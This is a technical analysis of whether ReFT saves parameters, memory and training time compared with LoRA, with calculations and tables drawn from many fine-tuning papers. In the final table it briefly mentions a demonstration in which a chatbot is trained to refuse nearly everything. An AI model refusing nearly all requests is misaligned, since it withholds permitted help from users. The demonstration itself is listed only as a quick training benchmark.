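Comparing ReFT with a small LoRA is fair only if the LoRA can learn the task. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Thinking Machines, tests whether small LoRAs can. The company, which had no part in the ReFT work, trained Llama and Qwen models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition.

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The researchers attribute this to how little information the training provides. Each attempt at a problem receives a single reward, which they count as about one bit, so training on roughly 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts each provides about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B has close to 3 million parameters to store them.

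This argument also applies to ReFT. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so even rank-1 DiReFT, with 262,176 parameters, would have room for 320,000 bits. In the GSM8K runs in *PreFT*, rank-1 DiReFT reached 66.9% at its best learning rate, the same as rank 8, which is consistent with this. A large LoRA has far more parameters than the task requires in this kind of training, so any small method that works can easily beat it on parameter count.

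Supervised training supplies much more information, because every token in a response is a target. In this setting, low-rank LoRAs learned as fast as full fine-tuning at first, then more slowly once they ran short of capacity. Higher-rank LoRAs trained for more steps before slowing down. A tiny LoRA or ReFT is therefore more likely to fall behind on a large dataset.

LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices it is applied to. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA at rank 256 on only the attention matrices did worse than LoRA at rank 128 on only the feed-forward matrices, though each had about 250 million parameters. This supports the decision in *ReFT* not to use an attention-only LoRA as a baseline. It also means that a fair small LoRA should have a low rank and cover all the matrices, as the rank-1 LoRA in *PreFT* does.

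### Baselines with the wrong learning rate

Thinking Machines also found that, across 14 models, LoRA needs a learning rate about 10 times higher than full fine-tuning. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide to the company's training service, people often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA. LoRA then learns too slowly, which makes a new method with a properly tuned rate look better than it is.

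Two studies from 2026 found this problem in the literature on LoRA variants. *Learning Rate Matters* re-evaluates ten LoRA methods under one protocol and finds that plain LoRA often matches or beats the newer ones once each has a suitable learning rate. It concludes that poorly chosen rates had created a false impression of progress. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, plain LoRA's average score on one group of classification tasks rose from 54.22 at the lowest learning rate to 90.75 at a much higher one. Some variants were ahead at low rates, but their lead shrank as LoRA approached its best score.

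Neither study tests ReFT, so neither can show that the 2024 LoRA scores were too low. But they make it risky to attribute a 4- or 5-point lead over copied baseline scores to the new method.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), also from the ReFT group, compares the methods on a different task, making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The benchmark covers 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so failing on one pulls it down sharply.

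ReFT-r1 learns a single vector w for each concept. To measure how strongly the text already expresses the concept, it takes h · w for each token, where h is the token's representation, and averages the largest positive values. It then adds w multiplied by this average to every token's representation. The vector has d parameters, half as many as rank-1 LoRA uses on one d × d matrix.

In *AxBench*, prompting, which trains no parameters, did best overall, followed by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning methods include both LoRA and LoReFT, so this ranking doesn't show whether changing weights works better than editing representations. Among the other representation methods, only ReFT-r1 was competitive. *AxBench* shows that one vector can do a narrow task fairly well, but it doesn't compare LoRA and ReFT at equal parameter counts.

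The benchmark's rankings may also depend on how much work went into each method. Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden representations into many separate features, did poorly in the original comparison. But in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got close to the benchmark's LoRA score after selecting and labelling the features with a supervised procedure.

### Editing representations or an oversized LoRA?

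Much of LoRA's extra size in the 2024 comparisons may have been unnecessary. On Llama 3.1 8B, increasing LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 raised the average score after Tülu-3 training only from 49.6 to 49.7. Rank-16 DiReFT has one-fortieth as many parameters as rank-64 LoRA but 1.6 times as many as rank-1 LoRA, so the saving a researcher reports depends on which LoRA rank they compare it with.

LoRA also uses parameters more efficiently at larger parameter counts, at least as measured by held-out loss on Tülu-3. With the instruction-tuned 8B model, rank-4 LoRA reached a loss of 0.617 with 10.5 million parameters, while rank-256 DiReFT reached 0.618 with 67 million.

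ReFT's advantage is at small parameter counts. LoRA on all seven matrices needs at least 2.62 million parameters on this model, while rank-1 DiReFT uses a tenth of that. In the best GSM8K runs after reinforcement learning, this tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about 4 points, from 71.2% to 66.9%. LoRA can also shrink further by adapting fewer matrices, so ReFT isn't the only option at very small sizes.

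These experiments used DiReFT on every token, while the 2024 claim was about LoReFT on a few prompt tokens. None of the studies discussed here repeats the commonsense or AlpacaEval comparison with a well-tuned rank-1 LoRA, so LoReFT may still have a real accuracy lead on those two tests.

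## Do fewer trainable parameters reduce training memory?

Training fewer parameters reduces memory, but LoRA already achieves most of that reduction. On a 7-billion-parameter model, switching from the published LoRA baseline to LoReFT cuts the trainable parameters by a factor of 27 but the memory for a moderately sized batch by only about 3%. Apart from the parameter count, editing representations may save more memory because LoRA has to store more intermediate results. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of LoReFT's and LoRA's measured peak memory, so the evidence comes from calculation and from tests of similar methods.

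### The four parts of peak memory

Peak memory determines whether a training run fits on a given GPU. Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces*, divide it into four parts:

peak memory ≈ weights + gradients + optimizer state + activations

Only the gradients and the optimizer state, which includes Adam's running averages, shrink in proportion to the number of trainable parameters. Activations, the intermediate forward-pass results that the backward pass uses, grow with batch size, sequence length, hidden size and the number of layers.

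In 16-bit training with the Adam optimizer, a trainable parameter typically takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy that the optimizer updates, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. *LoRAFusion* (2025), a paper on speeding up LoRA training, uses the same total for full fine-tuning. A frozen 16-bit parameter takes only 2 bytes.

### Memory for a 7B model

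LLaMA-7B has 6.74 billion weights, which take 13.5 GB at 16 bits each. The LoRA baseline in *ReFT* has 56.1 million trainable parameters and needs another 0.90 GB for them at 16 bytes each. LoReFT has 2.1 million and needs 0.03 GB.

The activation figure comes from *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression*, by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025). They trained a rank-64 LoRA on LLaMA-2 7B, which has the same dimensions, and processed 16 sequences of 256 tokens at a time. Of the 29.7 GB the run used, the base model took 12.5 GB and activations took 16.8 GB, leaving 0.4 GB for everything else, including the gradients and optimizer state. These figures appear to be in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal ones, so the activations come to 18.1 decimal GB.

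| Memory in GB, 16 sequences of 256 tokens | LoRA, 56.1 million parameters | LoReFT, 2.1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Trainable parameters, gradients and optimizer state | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Activations, assumed equal | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Total | 32.5 | 31.6 |

The difference is 0.86 GB, or 2.7% of the LoRA total. With a single sequence of 256 tokens, activations would take only about 1.1 GB and the saving would rise to 5.6%. The saving would be about 1% in the largest configurations that Shi and colleagues considered, where the additional memory reached 64 GB. *LoRAFusion* allows 32 bytes for each LoRA parameter instead of 16, which would double the saving in the table to about 5%. LoReFT would save only 0.19 GB compared with a rank-8 LoRA on the same matrices.

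Training fewer parameters than LoRA does saves little memory, because LoRA has already removed most of the memory that can be saved this way. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B would take 108 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, at 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA trains 120 times fewer parameters and saves about 93 GB. Reducing the number of trainable parameters by another factor of 27 saves less than 1 GB.

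LoRA's measured memory savings also shrink as activations grow. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a test on LLaMA-2 7B with one sequence per batch, in which full fine-tuning needed about 60 GB and LoRA about 23 GB. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), LoRA reduced peak memory by about 40% compared with full fine-tuning at small batch sizes, but only by about 15% at larger ones.

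*Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) tests the effect of parameter count more directly, because it includes LoRA at two ranks on LLaMA-3 8B. Cutting the rank from 32 to 8 reduced the trainable parameters from 18.9 million to 4.7 million and peak memory from 32,095 MB to 31,724 MB, a drop of 1.2%. The paper's own method, GenLoRA, generates LoRA's matrices from a smaller set of parameters. At rank 32 it had 8.7 times fewer parameters than LoRA and saved 223 MB. At rank 8 it had 4.8 times fewer and saved 1,264 MB. Most of the saving at rank 8 must have had another cause, since it was larger than the saving at rank 32 even though the reduction in parameters was smaller.

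### Why activations remain when the weights are frozen

The backward pass still runs through every layer after the earliest edit, even when the weights are frozen. In a guide to fine-tuning costs, Raschka says this is why LoRA still needs memory for activations.

Some steps can pass a gradient back without any stored activations. If a frozen matrix W turns x into Wx, the gradient for x is Wᵀ times the gradient for the output. Computing it requires W, which is already in memory, but not x.

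The backward pass through a nonlinear step, by contrast, requires stored values. The slope of x² is 2x, for example, so computing it requires x. A Transformer has nonlinear steps in its normalization, attention and feed-forward parts. For attention, Shi and colleagues list the stored values as the queries, keys, values and attention scores. Their measurement works out at about 138 KB per token in each layer, about the same as 17 hidden representations of 4,096 numbers each.

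Training fewer values saves almost no activation memory if the edits stay in the same places. For example, a rank-1 edit after the first layer needs nearly the same backward pass as a rank-64 edit there.

### Where ReFT could save memory

LoRA needs some activations that the frozen model doesn't. Its correction is BAx, and the gradient for A depends on x, so the GPU has to keep the input to every adapted matrix. The published baseline adapts five matrices in each layer, but the query, key and value matrices share an input, so there are only three inputs to store. Two have 4,096 numbers per token and the third, a feed-forward input, has 11,008, which makes 19,200 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, the stored inputs take about 5.0 GB for the batch in the table.

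LoReFT doesn't modify those matrices, so it doesn't need to store their inputs. The table assumes equal activation memory for both methods, so it may overstate LoReFT's total by several gigabytes. This potential saving is nearly six times the 0.86 GB saved by having fewer parameters. LoRA can't match it by lowering its rank, because even a rank-1 LoRA needs the same inputs.

Tests of LoRA variants support this estimate. LoRA-FA freezes A and trains only B, so it can discard x and keep the r numbers in Ax. In tests by Tenison and colleagues, it lowered LoRA's peak memory from 13.7 to 11.0 GB on one dataset and from 20.6 to 14.5 GB on another. In a code change reproduced by SemanticDiff, a developer of Hugging Face's PEFT library compared two LoRAs with 9.2 and 9.5 million parameters. The one on attention matrices reserved 20.7 GB. The one on feed-forward matrices reserved 23.0 GB, probably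 because it has wider inputs to store.

ReFT can save much more memory if it edits only late layers, because backpropagation doesn't need activations from the layers before the first edit. If the first edit in a 32-layer model comes after layer 24, only the last eight layers need stored activations, and activation memory would fall from 18.1 GB to about 4.5 GB. This calculation assumes that nearly all activation memory is in the Transformer layers. *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (2025) cites an estimate that these layers account for over 99.9% of it.

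Editing only late layers saves training memory because backpropagation can stop at the earliest edited layer. The main LoReFT runs on reasoning tasks edited all 32 layers, so they couldn't save memory this way. The instruction-tuning runs edited only four layers, which helps only if the earliest of the four is late in the model. Applying LoRA only to late layers gives the same benefit, but either method may lose accuracy when restricted this way.

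Editing only a few token positions saves less memory. The gradient for LoReFT's matrix W depends on the hidden representation at each edited position. Storing these representations for 22 positions per sequence would take about 0.09 GB across 32 layers, compared with 1.07 GB for all 256 positions. But an edit near the start of the prompt can affect every later token through attention, so the backward pass still needs the model's own activations for those tokens. The DiReFT version that Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested edits either the whole prompt or every token, so it loses most of this small saving.

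### The cost of keeping directions orthonormal

LoReFT also has to keep the rows of R orthonormal during training, and the memory this takes depends on the software. A routine that works only with R's few rows needs very little, but one that extends R to a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would use 67 MB per layer at 32-bit precision. For 32 layers, that comes to 2.1 GB, more than twice what LoReFT saves by training fewer parameters.

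Other methods with orthogonality constraints use more memory than LoRA in some measurements and less in others. *LOFT* (2026) measures several of them on the same GPU with the same batch sizes. BOFT used 41% more memory than LoRA on GLUE but 7% less on VTAB, a set of image-classification tasks. PSOFT used less than LoRA on both. In *HOFT* (2025), two further methods needed at most 9.6% and 20.8% more memory than LoRA in one comparison. All of these methods constrain changes to weight matrices, so their memory use is only a rough guide to LoReFT's. DiReFT has no orthogonality constraint, so it avoids any extra memory the constraint requires.

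### Measurements of methods similar to ReFT

*ReFT* gives only an upper limit on LoReFT's memory use. Each experiment ran on a single GPU, either an NVIDIA A100 (40 or 80 GB) or an RTX 6000, with the base model in 16-bit precision.

Researchers have measured IA3 and SSF, two methods that rescale activations, alongside LoRA or full fine-tuning. Both methods are more similar to RED than to LoReFT. IA3 multiplies activations by learned vectors at several points in each layer. Tenison and colleagues tested it and their own method, LARS, on Llama 3.2 1B. LARS averages a sequence's hidden states, adds the last token's state, computes one correction from the result and applies it to every token.

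| Llama 3.2 1B, reasoning tasks | Trainable share | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.45% | 19.06 GB | 76.2% |
| AdaLoRA, which varies the rank by matrix | 0.45% | 16.06 GB | 75.8% |
| IA3 | 0.01% | 19.83 GB | 71.7% |
| Prefix tuning | 0.03% | 13.47 GB | 39.2% |
| LARS | 0.67% | 13.55 GB | 75.6% |

IA3 trained about 45 times fewer parameters than LoRA but used 4% more memory. LARS trained about 50% more parameters than LoRA but used 29% less memory. Tenison and colleagues attribute IA3's memory use to the way it scales activations. The gradient for a scaling vector depends on the activations it multiplies, so the GPU has to store those activations for every token.

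These are single runs, and the published table probably has an error elsewhere. It lists nearly the same memory values for Llama 3.2 1B on a second group of tasks as for Qwen 2.5 7B on reasoning. Both sets give 35.72 GB for LoRA, which is implausible for models that differ about sixfold in size. The reasoning results for Llama aren't among the repeated values, but a 4% difference is too small to be strong evidence. The order also reversed on a CPU, where IA3 used 19.8 GB and LoRA used 32.3 GB at 1,024 tokens.

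The same paper also breaks down training memory for LoRA on Llama 3.2 1B. The trained weights, gradients and optimizer state took 90 MB in total. At 5,120 tokens, activations took an estimated 36 GB, of which the paper attributes 22 GB to the adapter. Reducing LoRA's parameter count to zero while storing the same activations would therefore save about 0.2% of memory.

The paper attributes much of the adapter's share of memory to the short vectors of r numbers inside LoRA. But the parameter count matches rank 8 on all seven matrices in each layer, and at that rank, the vectors would take only about 18 MB per sequence. The inputs to the adapted matrices are a more likely cause, and LoReFT wouldn't have to store them.

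SSF (scale-and-shift features) multiplies activations by one learned vector and adds another, as RED does. Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026), in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, measured its training memory on ViT-B/16, an 86-million-parameter image model. SSF trained 0.3% of the parameters but peaked at 23.5 GB, compared with 21.7 GB for full fine-tuning. Teuber, Archit and Pape (2025), in *Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning of Segment Anything Model*, found a similar gap on a model that outlines objects in images. In every row below, 4.1 million of the trainable parameters are outside the image encoder, the large component that the methods adapt.

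| Segment Anything, smallest version | Trainable parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7 million | 52.1 GB |
| LoRA | 5.3 million | 51.2 GB |
| SSF | 4.3 million | 53.3 GB |
| Bias terms only | 4.2 million | 50.1 GB |
| Encoder frozen, with no adapter | 4.1 million | 35.5 GB |

Teuber and colleagues write that they don't know why memory fell so little when the parameter count fell so much. The likely reason is that activations have to be stored for the backward pass. Training only bias terms took 3.2 GB less memory than SSF with almost the same number of parameters, which fits this explanation because the gradient for a scale in SSF depends on the activation and the gradient for a bias doesn't. Memory fell sharply only when the encoder had nothing to train and the backward pass could stop before reaching it.

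These results don't show that ReFT would use more memory than full fine-tuning on a language model. Both image models are small, so their gradients and optimizer state take only about 1 GB in full fine-tuning, compared with tens of gigabytes for a 7B model. SSF also rescales the output of each operation inside a layer, while RED makes one edit per layer and LoReFT usually edits the representations of only a few tokens.

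### Checkpointing and quantization save more

Two common techniques reduce the larger parts of training memory, and both work with LoRA. Gradient checkpointing stores only some activations, such as the input to each layer, and recomputes the others during the backward pass, which takes extra computation. In measurements by Tenison and colleagues at 5,120 tokens, checkpointing reduced the base model's estimated activation memory from 13.8 GB to 0.8 GB.

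Results from Shi and colleagues also show how much memory checkpointing can save, though their paper is about compression. Their method, LoRAct, stores an approximation of each activation matrix as the product of two smaller ones. At its mildest setting, activation memory fell from 16.8 GB with plain LoRA to 2.7 GB. But for 4,096 tokens of width 4,096, the two smaller matrices at that setting hold exactly as many numbers as the original, so compression saved nothing and the drop must come from recomputing activations. The 16.8 GB must therefore have been measured without checkpointing, although the paper's description of its setup could suggest otherwise. Stronger compression reduced activation memory further, to 1.2 GB, with no loss of accuracy on MMLU. The LoRA rank was 64 throughout.

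Quantization stores the frozen weights at lower precision. At 4 bits each, LLaMA-7B's weights take about 3.4 GB instead of 13.5 GB. QLoRA, which trains LoRA on a quantized model, saves this memory but must still store the activations. *LoRA-FA* (2023) reports a test on LLaMA-2 7B in which QLoRA ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU, while LoRA-FA needed 52.2 GB with unquantized weights. More efficient GPU code can also reduce memory use. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reports a 60% reduction from Liger Kernel, a set of GPU routines.

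ReFT's lower parameter count matters more once an engineer applies these techniques. With 4-bit weights and checkpointing, the run in the worked example would need about 7.2 GB using the published LoRA baseline and 6.3 GB using LoReFT, a saving of 12%. Compared with a rank-8 LoRA, the saving would be about 3%.

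## Do fewer trainable parameters shorten training?

Once the base model is frozen, training fewer parameters makes each training step only slightly faster. LoRA and ReFT both freeze the base model, which removes about a third of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning. Nearly all the remaining work is on the frozen weights, so it hardly depends on adapter size. Total training time also depends on how many passes a method makes through the data and how many trial runs it takes to find good settings. On reasoning tasks, LoReFT made two to four times as many passes as the LoRA baselines.

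### Arithmetic per token

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass computes gradients for the activations, which carry the error back to earlier layers, and gradients for the weights. Each of these two computations takes about another 2N operations, so full fine-tuning takes about 6N operations per token.

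Freezing the model's weights removes only the part of the backward pass that computes their gradients. LoRA and ReFT therefore both take about 4N operations per token, where N is the number of frozen parameters, plus roughly 6 for each trainable parameter in use.

| LLaMA-7B | Trainable parameters | Billion operations per token | Share of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.74 billion | 40.4 | 100% |
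| LoRA, rank 32, five matrices per layer | 56.1 million | 27.3 | 67.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8, same matrices | 14.0 million | 27.0 | 66.9% |
| LoReFT, rank 8, all layers | 2.1 million | 27.0 | 66.7% |

Switching from the published LoRA baseline to LoReFT cuts the trainable parameters by a factor of 27 and the arithmetic by about 1.2%. Switching from the rank-8 LoRA cuts the arithmetic by about 0.3%. The LoReFT row is calculated with edits to every token. LoReFT normally edits only a few, but the adapter's share of the arithmetic is already so small that counting only those edits would barely change the total.

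Freezing weights can also save less than a third of the compute. Attention compares tokens with one another using arithmetic that involves no weights, so freezing doesn't reduce it. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, this raises the compute for LoRA or ReFT to about 70% of that for full fine-tuning. Gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations, adds roughly another forward pass to every method. The totals become 8N for full fine-tuning and 6N for LoRA or ReFT, and the saving falls to a quarter.

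These counts also leave out the computation needed to keep LoReFT's directions orthonormal, which DiReFT avoids. *ReFT* reports no side-by-side training times for the two methods.

### When every edit is in a late layer

For both LoRA and ReFT, stopping the backward pass at the earliest trained component saves time as well as activation memory. If the first edit in a 32-layer model comes after layer 24, the backward pass covers only the last eight layers. Compute falls from 4N to about 2.5N, or 42% of the compute for full fine-tuning. It can't fall below 2N, because the forward pass always runs in full.

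The main LoReFT experiments saved little computation by stopping backpropagation at the lowest edited layer. Even in instruction tuning, where LoReFT edited only layers 3, 9, 18 and 24 (counting from zero), gradients still passed through 28 layers. That takes about 3.75N operations, 6% fewer than LoRA on every layer. A small demonstration in *ReFT* edited only layer 15, which takes about 3N operations, half as many as full fine-tuning.

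### Measured time per step

Kialy and Ben-Artzi measured the resources that one epoch (a pass through 1,000 training images) requires with seven methods of fine-tuning ViT-B/16, an 86-million-parameter image model. Three of the methods, GPS, SPT and their own CFT, train selected weights from the existing model. Pro-VPT adds artificial tokens to the input and trains them, and SSF scales and shifts activations, much as RED does.

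| Method | Share of parameters trained | Trillion operations per epoch | Seconds per epoch | Time relative to full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 52.6 | 3.73 | 1.00 |
| CFT | 17% | 42.6 | 2.89 | 0.77 |
| SPT | 1.2% | 40.1 | 3.97 | 1.06 |
| LoRA | 0.4% | 36.0 | 2.75 | 0.74 |
| SSF | 0.3% | 35.8 | 3.39 | 0.91 |
| GPS | 0.3% | 52.6 | 3.75 | 1.01 |
| Pro-VPT | 0.1% | 79.3 | 6.31 | 1.69 |

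The share of parameters trained varies by a factor of 1,000, but operations per epoch range only from 68% to 151% of full fine-tuning, and time from 74% to 169%. Pro-VPT trains the fewest parameters but was the slowest method, partly because it makes an extra gradient pass in each epoch. GPS trains 0.3% of the weights but takes as many operations as full fine-tuning, because it computes gradients for all the weights and then discards most of them.

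LoRA and SSF both come out at 68%, close to the two thirds that the count predicts. But an epoch with SSF took 23% longer than one with LoRA, probably because scaling and shifting involve little arithmetic but make the GPU read and write whole sets of activations. Each method also ran in its own published implementation, so some of the difference may come from the code. RED would probably spend less time on these reads and writes than SSF because it makes one edit per layer, and LoReFT would probably spend even less because it usually edits only a few tokens.

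Teuber and colleagues also timed training steps on three sizes of Segment Anything. As in their memory tests, the methods adapted only the image encoder.

| Seconds per training step | Smallest version | Middle version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.44 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| LoRA | 1.44 | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| QLoRA | 1.50 | 2.06 | 2.49 |
| Encoder frozen, with no adapter | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.51 |

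On the smallest version, the researchers also measured 1.49 seconds for SSF and 1.42 seconds for training only the bias terms. As with memory, freezing the whole encoder was the only method that made a clear difference. QLoRA was slower than LoRA at every size, probably because the GPU has to convert the 4-bit weights to a higher precision each time it uses them.

LoRA saved less time here than the operation count predicts. Freezing the encoder without an adapter removes the gradient computation for both its weights and its activations, while LoRA still needs the activation gradients. LoRA should therefore save about half as much time, or 0.35 seconds per step on the largest version, but it saved none. These runs processed only two images at a time, and LoRA adds many small matrix multiplications that a GPU handles inefficiently. Hu and colleagues measured a 1.3-fold speedup on GPT-3, which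 is closer to the predicted maximum of 1.5.

### The effect of adapter size alone

Comparisons between methods mix the effect of parameter count with differences in design and code. Varying only LoRA's rank avoids this. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, with 20,000 training steps per run. The paper also gives timings for its own method, mHC, which replaces the single residual stream with several parallel streams and trains how each part of the model reads from and writes to them.

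| GPU | Method | Trainable parameters | Time | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | LoRA, rank 1 | 2.50 million | 57.8 hours | 20.1 kWh |
| A100 | LoRA, rank 14 | 35.0 million | 59.7 hours | 19.9 kWh |
| H100 | mHC, 2 streams | 2.62 million | 37.8 hours | 19.5 kWh |
| H100 | mHC, 4 streams | 9.44 million | 48.8 hours | 23.7 kWh |

With 14 times as many parameters, LoRA took 3% longer and used 1% less energy. The operation count predicts an increase of about 0.7%. The small drop in energy is probably measurement noise, and some of the difference in time may be too. Cutting LoRA from rank 14 to rank 1 would have saved about two hours in a run of two and a half days.

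Going from two streams to four made mHC 29% slower and raised its energy use by 22%. The frozen layers do the same amount of work in both cases, but the GPU has to store and combine twice as many streams. The parameter count also rose by a factor of 3.6, but a much larger increase in LoRA's parameter count had almost no effect on its training time. Oldenburg and colleagues note that their code isn't optimized, so these measurements probably overstate the time and energy a final version would need.

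The smallest version of mHC has only 384 trainable parameters on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. It lowered held-out loss from 2.00 to 1.77, while a rank-8 LoRA with 6 million parameters lowered it to 1.28. This version of mHC still uses four residual streams, which increases activation memory and reduces throughput, and the parameter count doesn't reflect either effect. ReFT doesn't multiply the residual stream, so it shouldn't have this particular overhead.

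Training time can also vary between methods with the same number of trainable parameters. *Breaking Information Islands in Sparse Tuning via Small-World Connectivity* (2026) introduces SWIFT, which trains selected blocks of each weight update, and compares it with eight other methods on LLaMA3-8B. All nine trained 0.88% of the parameters on the same type of GPU. SWIFT's total training time was 21.8% to 60.4% shorter than the others', so the slowest of the other eight took about twice as long as the fastest of them.

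Part of SWIFT's lead comes from training for two epochs, while DiaBlo, one of the other methods, trained for three. Dropping the third epoch saves 33.3% of the operations, which is also the largest such saving the paper reports.

### Epochs

LoReFT's longer schedule outweighs its small saving per step. In the main reasoning experiments, LoReFT trained for 6 epochs on commonsense questions and 12 on arithmetic, while the LoRA baselines trained for 3. Both methods use about 4N operations per token, so LoReFT did twice as much computation as LoRA on commonsense and four times as much on arithmetic. Even full fine-tuning for 3 epochs would take only 18N operations for each token in the dataset, compared with 24N for LoReFT on commonsense and 48N on arithmetic.

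To test whether extra training explained LoReFT's accuracy, the researchers repeated the experiments with 3 epochs and a batch size of 16, which matched the baselines' number of updates.

| Average accuracy in % | LoRA, 3 epochs | LoReFT, 3 epochs | LoReFT, 6 or 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
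| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 48.8 | 49.6 |

Halving the number of epochs lowered accuracy on commonsense questions by only 0.7 points on the 7B model and 0.2 on the 13B model. The extra epochs therefore explain little of LoReFT's lead over the copied LoRA scores, and a user could skip them and train for about as long as with LoRA.

On arithmetic, LoReFT needed the longer schedule, at least on the smaller model, LLaMA-7B. That schedule took four times LoRA's computation, and LoReFT's average was still 4.3 points below LoRA's. With 3 epochs, LoReFT's average fell by another 3.3 points, widening the gap to 7.6. The largest drop was on MAWPS, a collection of maths word problems, from 76.2% to 69.5%.

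The GLUE experiments used even more epochs. With RoBERTa-base, LoReFT trained for 20 epochs on one task, 40 on four and 60 on three. With RoBERTa-large, it trained for 20 or 30. *ReFT* doesn't list the epochs behind the LoRA scores it copied for GLUE, so these numbers don't show that LoReFT was slower than LoRA. They do show that training only 18,444 parameters can still take many epochs.

It isn't clear whether training fewer parameters generally increases the number of epochs needed. *ReFT* suggests the opposite for its own method, advising against high ranks and against editing too many tokens because both seem to slow convergence. But Kialy and Ben-Artzi found that CFT, which trained far more parameters than any other method except full fine-tuning, reached its best accuracy after 24 epochs on average, compared with 35 to 72 for the six other methods.

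Those six methods used schedules designed for long runs, which may have slowed their early progress. The researchers retuned them for shorter runs on six tasks, after which CFT led the best of them by only 0.7 to 1.0 points. They also enlarged three of the methods to train about as many parameters as CFT. After 10 epochs, this raised GPS's score by 3.1 points but changed LoRA's by less than one. The number of trainable parameters can therefore affect how quickly a method learns, but the effect was small for LoRA.

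The Segment Anything experiments also show that training time depends heavily on the number of steps. On the largest version, a LoRA step took as long as a full fine-tuning step, but LoRA reached its best result in 6.0 hours and full fine-tuning took 27.9 hours. On the smallest version, LoRA was slower, at 17.6 hours compared with 14.3. Teuber and colleagues stopped each run after 10 epochs without improvement, so a chance gain late in training could add hours, which makes total times from such runs much less reliable than times per step.

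### The search for good settings

Users who adapt a model to a new task usually try several settings before the final run, and these trials can easily use more compute than the run itself. Besides the usual settings, such as learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, LoReFT users must choose which positions and layers to intervene on, whether to share parameters across positions, and what rank to use.

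*ReFT* lists the values considered for each setting. Multiplying the numbers of options gives the size of each full grid.

| Search | Choices of positions, sharing, rank and layers | Full grid with all other settings |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT on LLaMA-7B, reasoning | 192 | 604,800 |
| DiReFT on LLaMA-7B, reasoning | 192 | 1,411,200 |
| LoReFT or DiReFT, instruction tuning | 144 | 5,760 |
| LoReFT or DiReFT, each GLUE task | 24 | 1,382,400 |

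The researchers can't have tried every combination. The first grid alone would take almost 21 years on one GPU at 18 minutes per run, the time they quote for a small instruction-tuning job. Even the 192 combinations in the first row, with everything else fixed, would take about 58 hours at that rate. *ReFT* doesn't state how many runs they made, so the total compute used for the search is unknown.

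The ReFT paper argues that, compared with LoRA, "the only additional consideration is which positions to intervene on". This is largely fair, since LoRA also requires choosing a rank and layers, and unlike LoReFT it requires choosing which matrices to adapt. If sharing parameters between positions counts as part of the choice of positions, that choice makes the hyperparameter grid for the reasoning tasks 12 times larger, because there are six sets of positions and two ways of sharing. But the paper also gives "the large hyperparameter search space" as a reason why the researchers haven't fully explored what ReFT can do, and it names automating the search as future work.

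Several findings make the search for good settings easier. The researchers tuned their reasoning settings only on grade-school maths problems with LLaMA-7B, then reused them for commonsense questions and for the 13B model, changing only the number of epochs for commonsense. They recommend starting with all layers, a low rank such as 4 and shared parameters, and tuning the learning rate and similar settings last. With the rank-scaled DiReFT from Lanpouthakoun and colleagues, users don't need to retune the learning rate for each rank.

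Reusing settings didn't work everywhere. For GLUE, the researchers tuned each task and model separately, with 16 searches each for LoReFT and DiReFT. The reasoning search used only 300 held-out problems. At around 25% accuracy, a score on 300 problems has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so with many settings tried, the best score was probably due partly to luck.

A larger search doesn't by itself make LoReFT slower to tune than LoRA. The researchers who produced the LoRA baselines also had to search, and *ReFT* doesn't report how much computing time either group spent.

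### ReFT's quoted training times

*ReFT* gives three training times, all on a single A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory.

| Task | Training examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, Llama-2 7B | 1,000 | 18 minutes |
| Following instructions and completing sentences in German, LLaMA-7B | 2,000, for 3 epochs | Under 10 minutes |
| Imitating a chatbot that refuses nearly everything, Llama-2-Chat | 5, for 100 epochs | Under 30 seconds |

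The paper doesn't report a LoRA time for any of these tasks, so the times show that the jobs were quick but not that ReFT made them quicker. In the first task, LoReFT edited four layers, starting with layer 3, and took about 3.75N operations per token, compared with about 4N for LoRA on all layers. If time is proportional to the operation count, LoRA would have finished the same number of steps in roughly 19 minutes.

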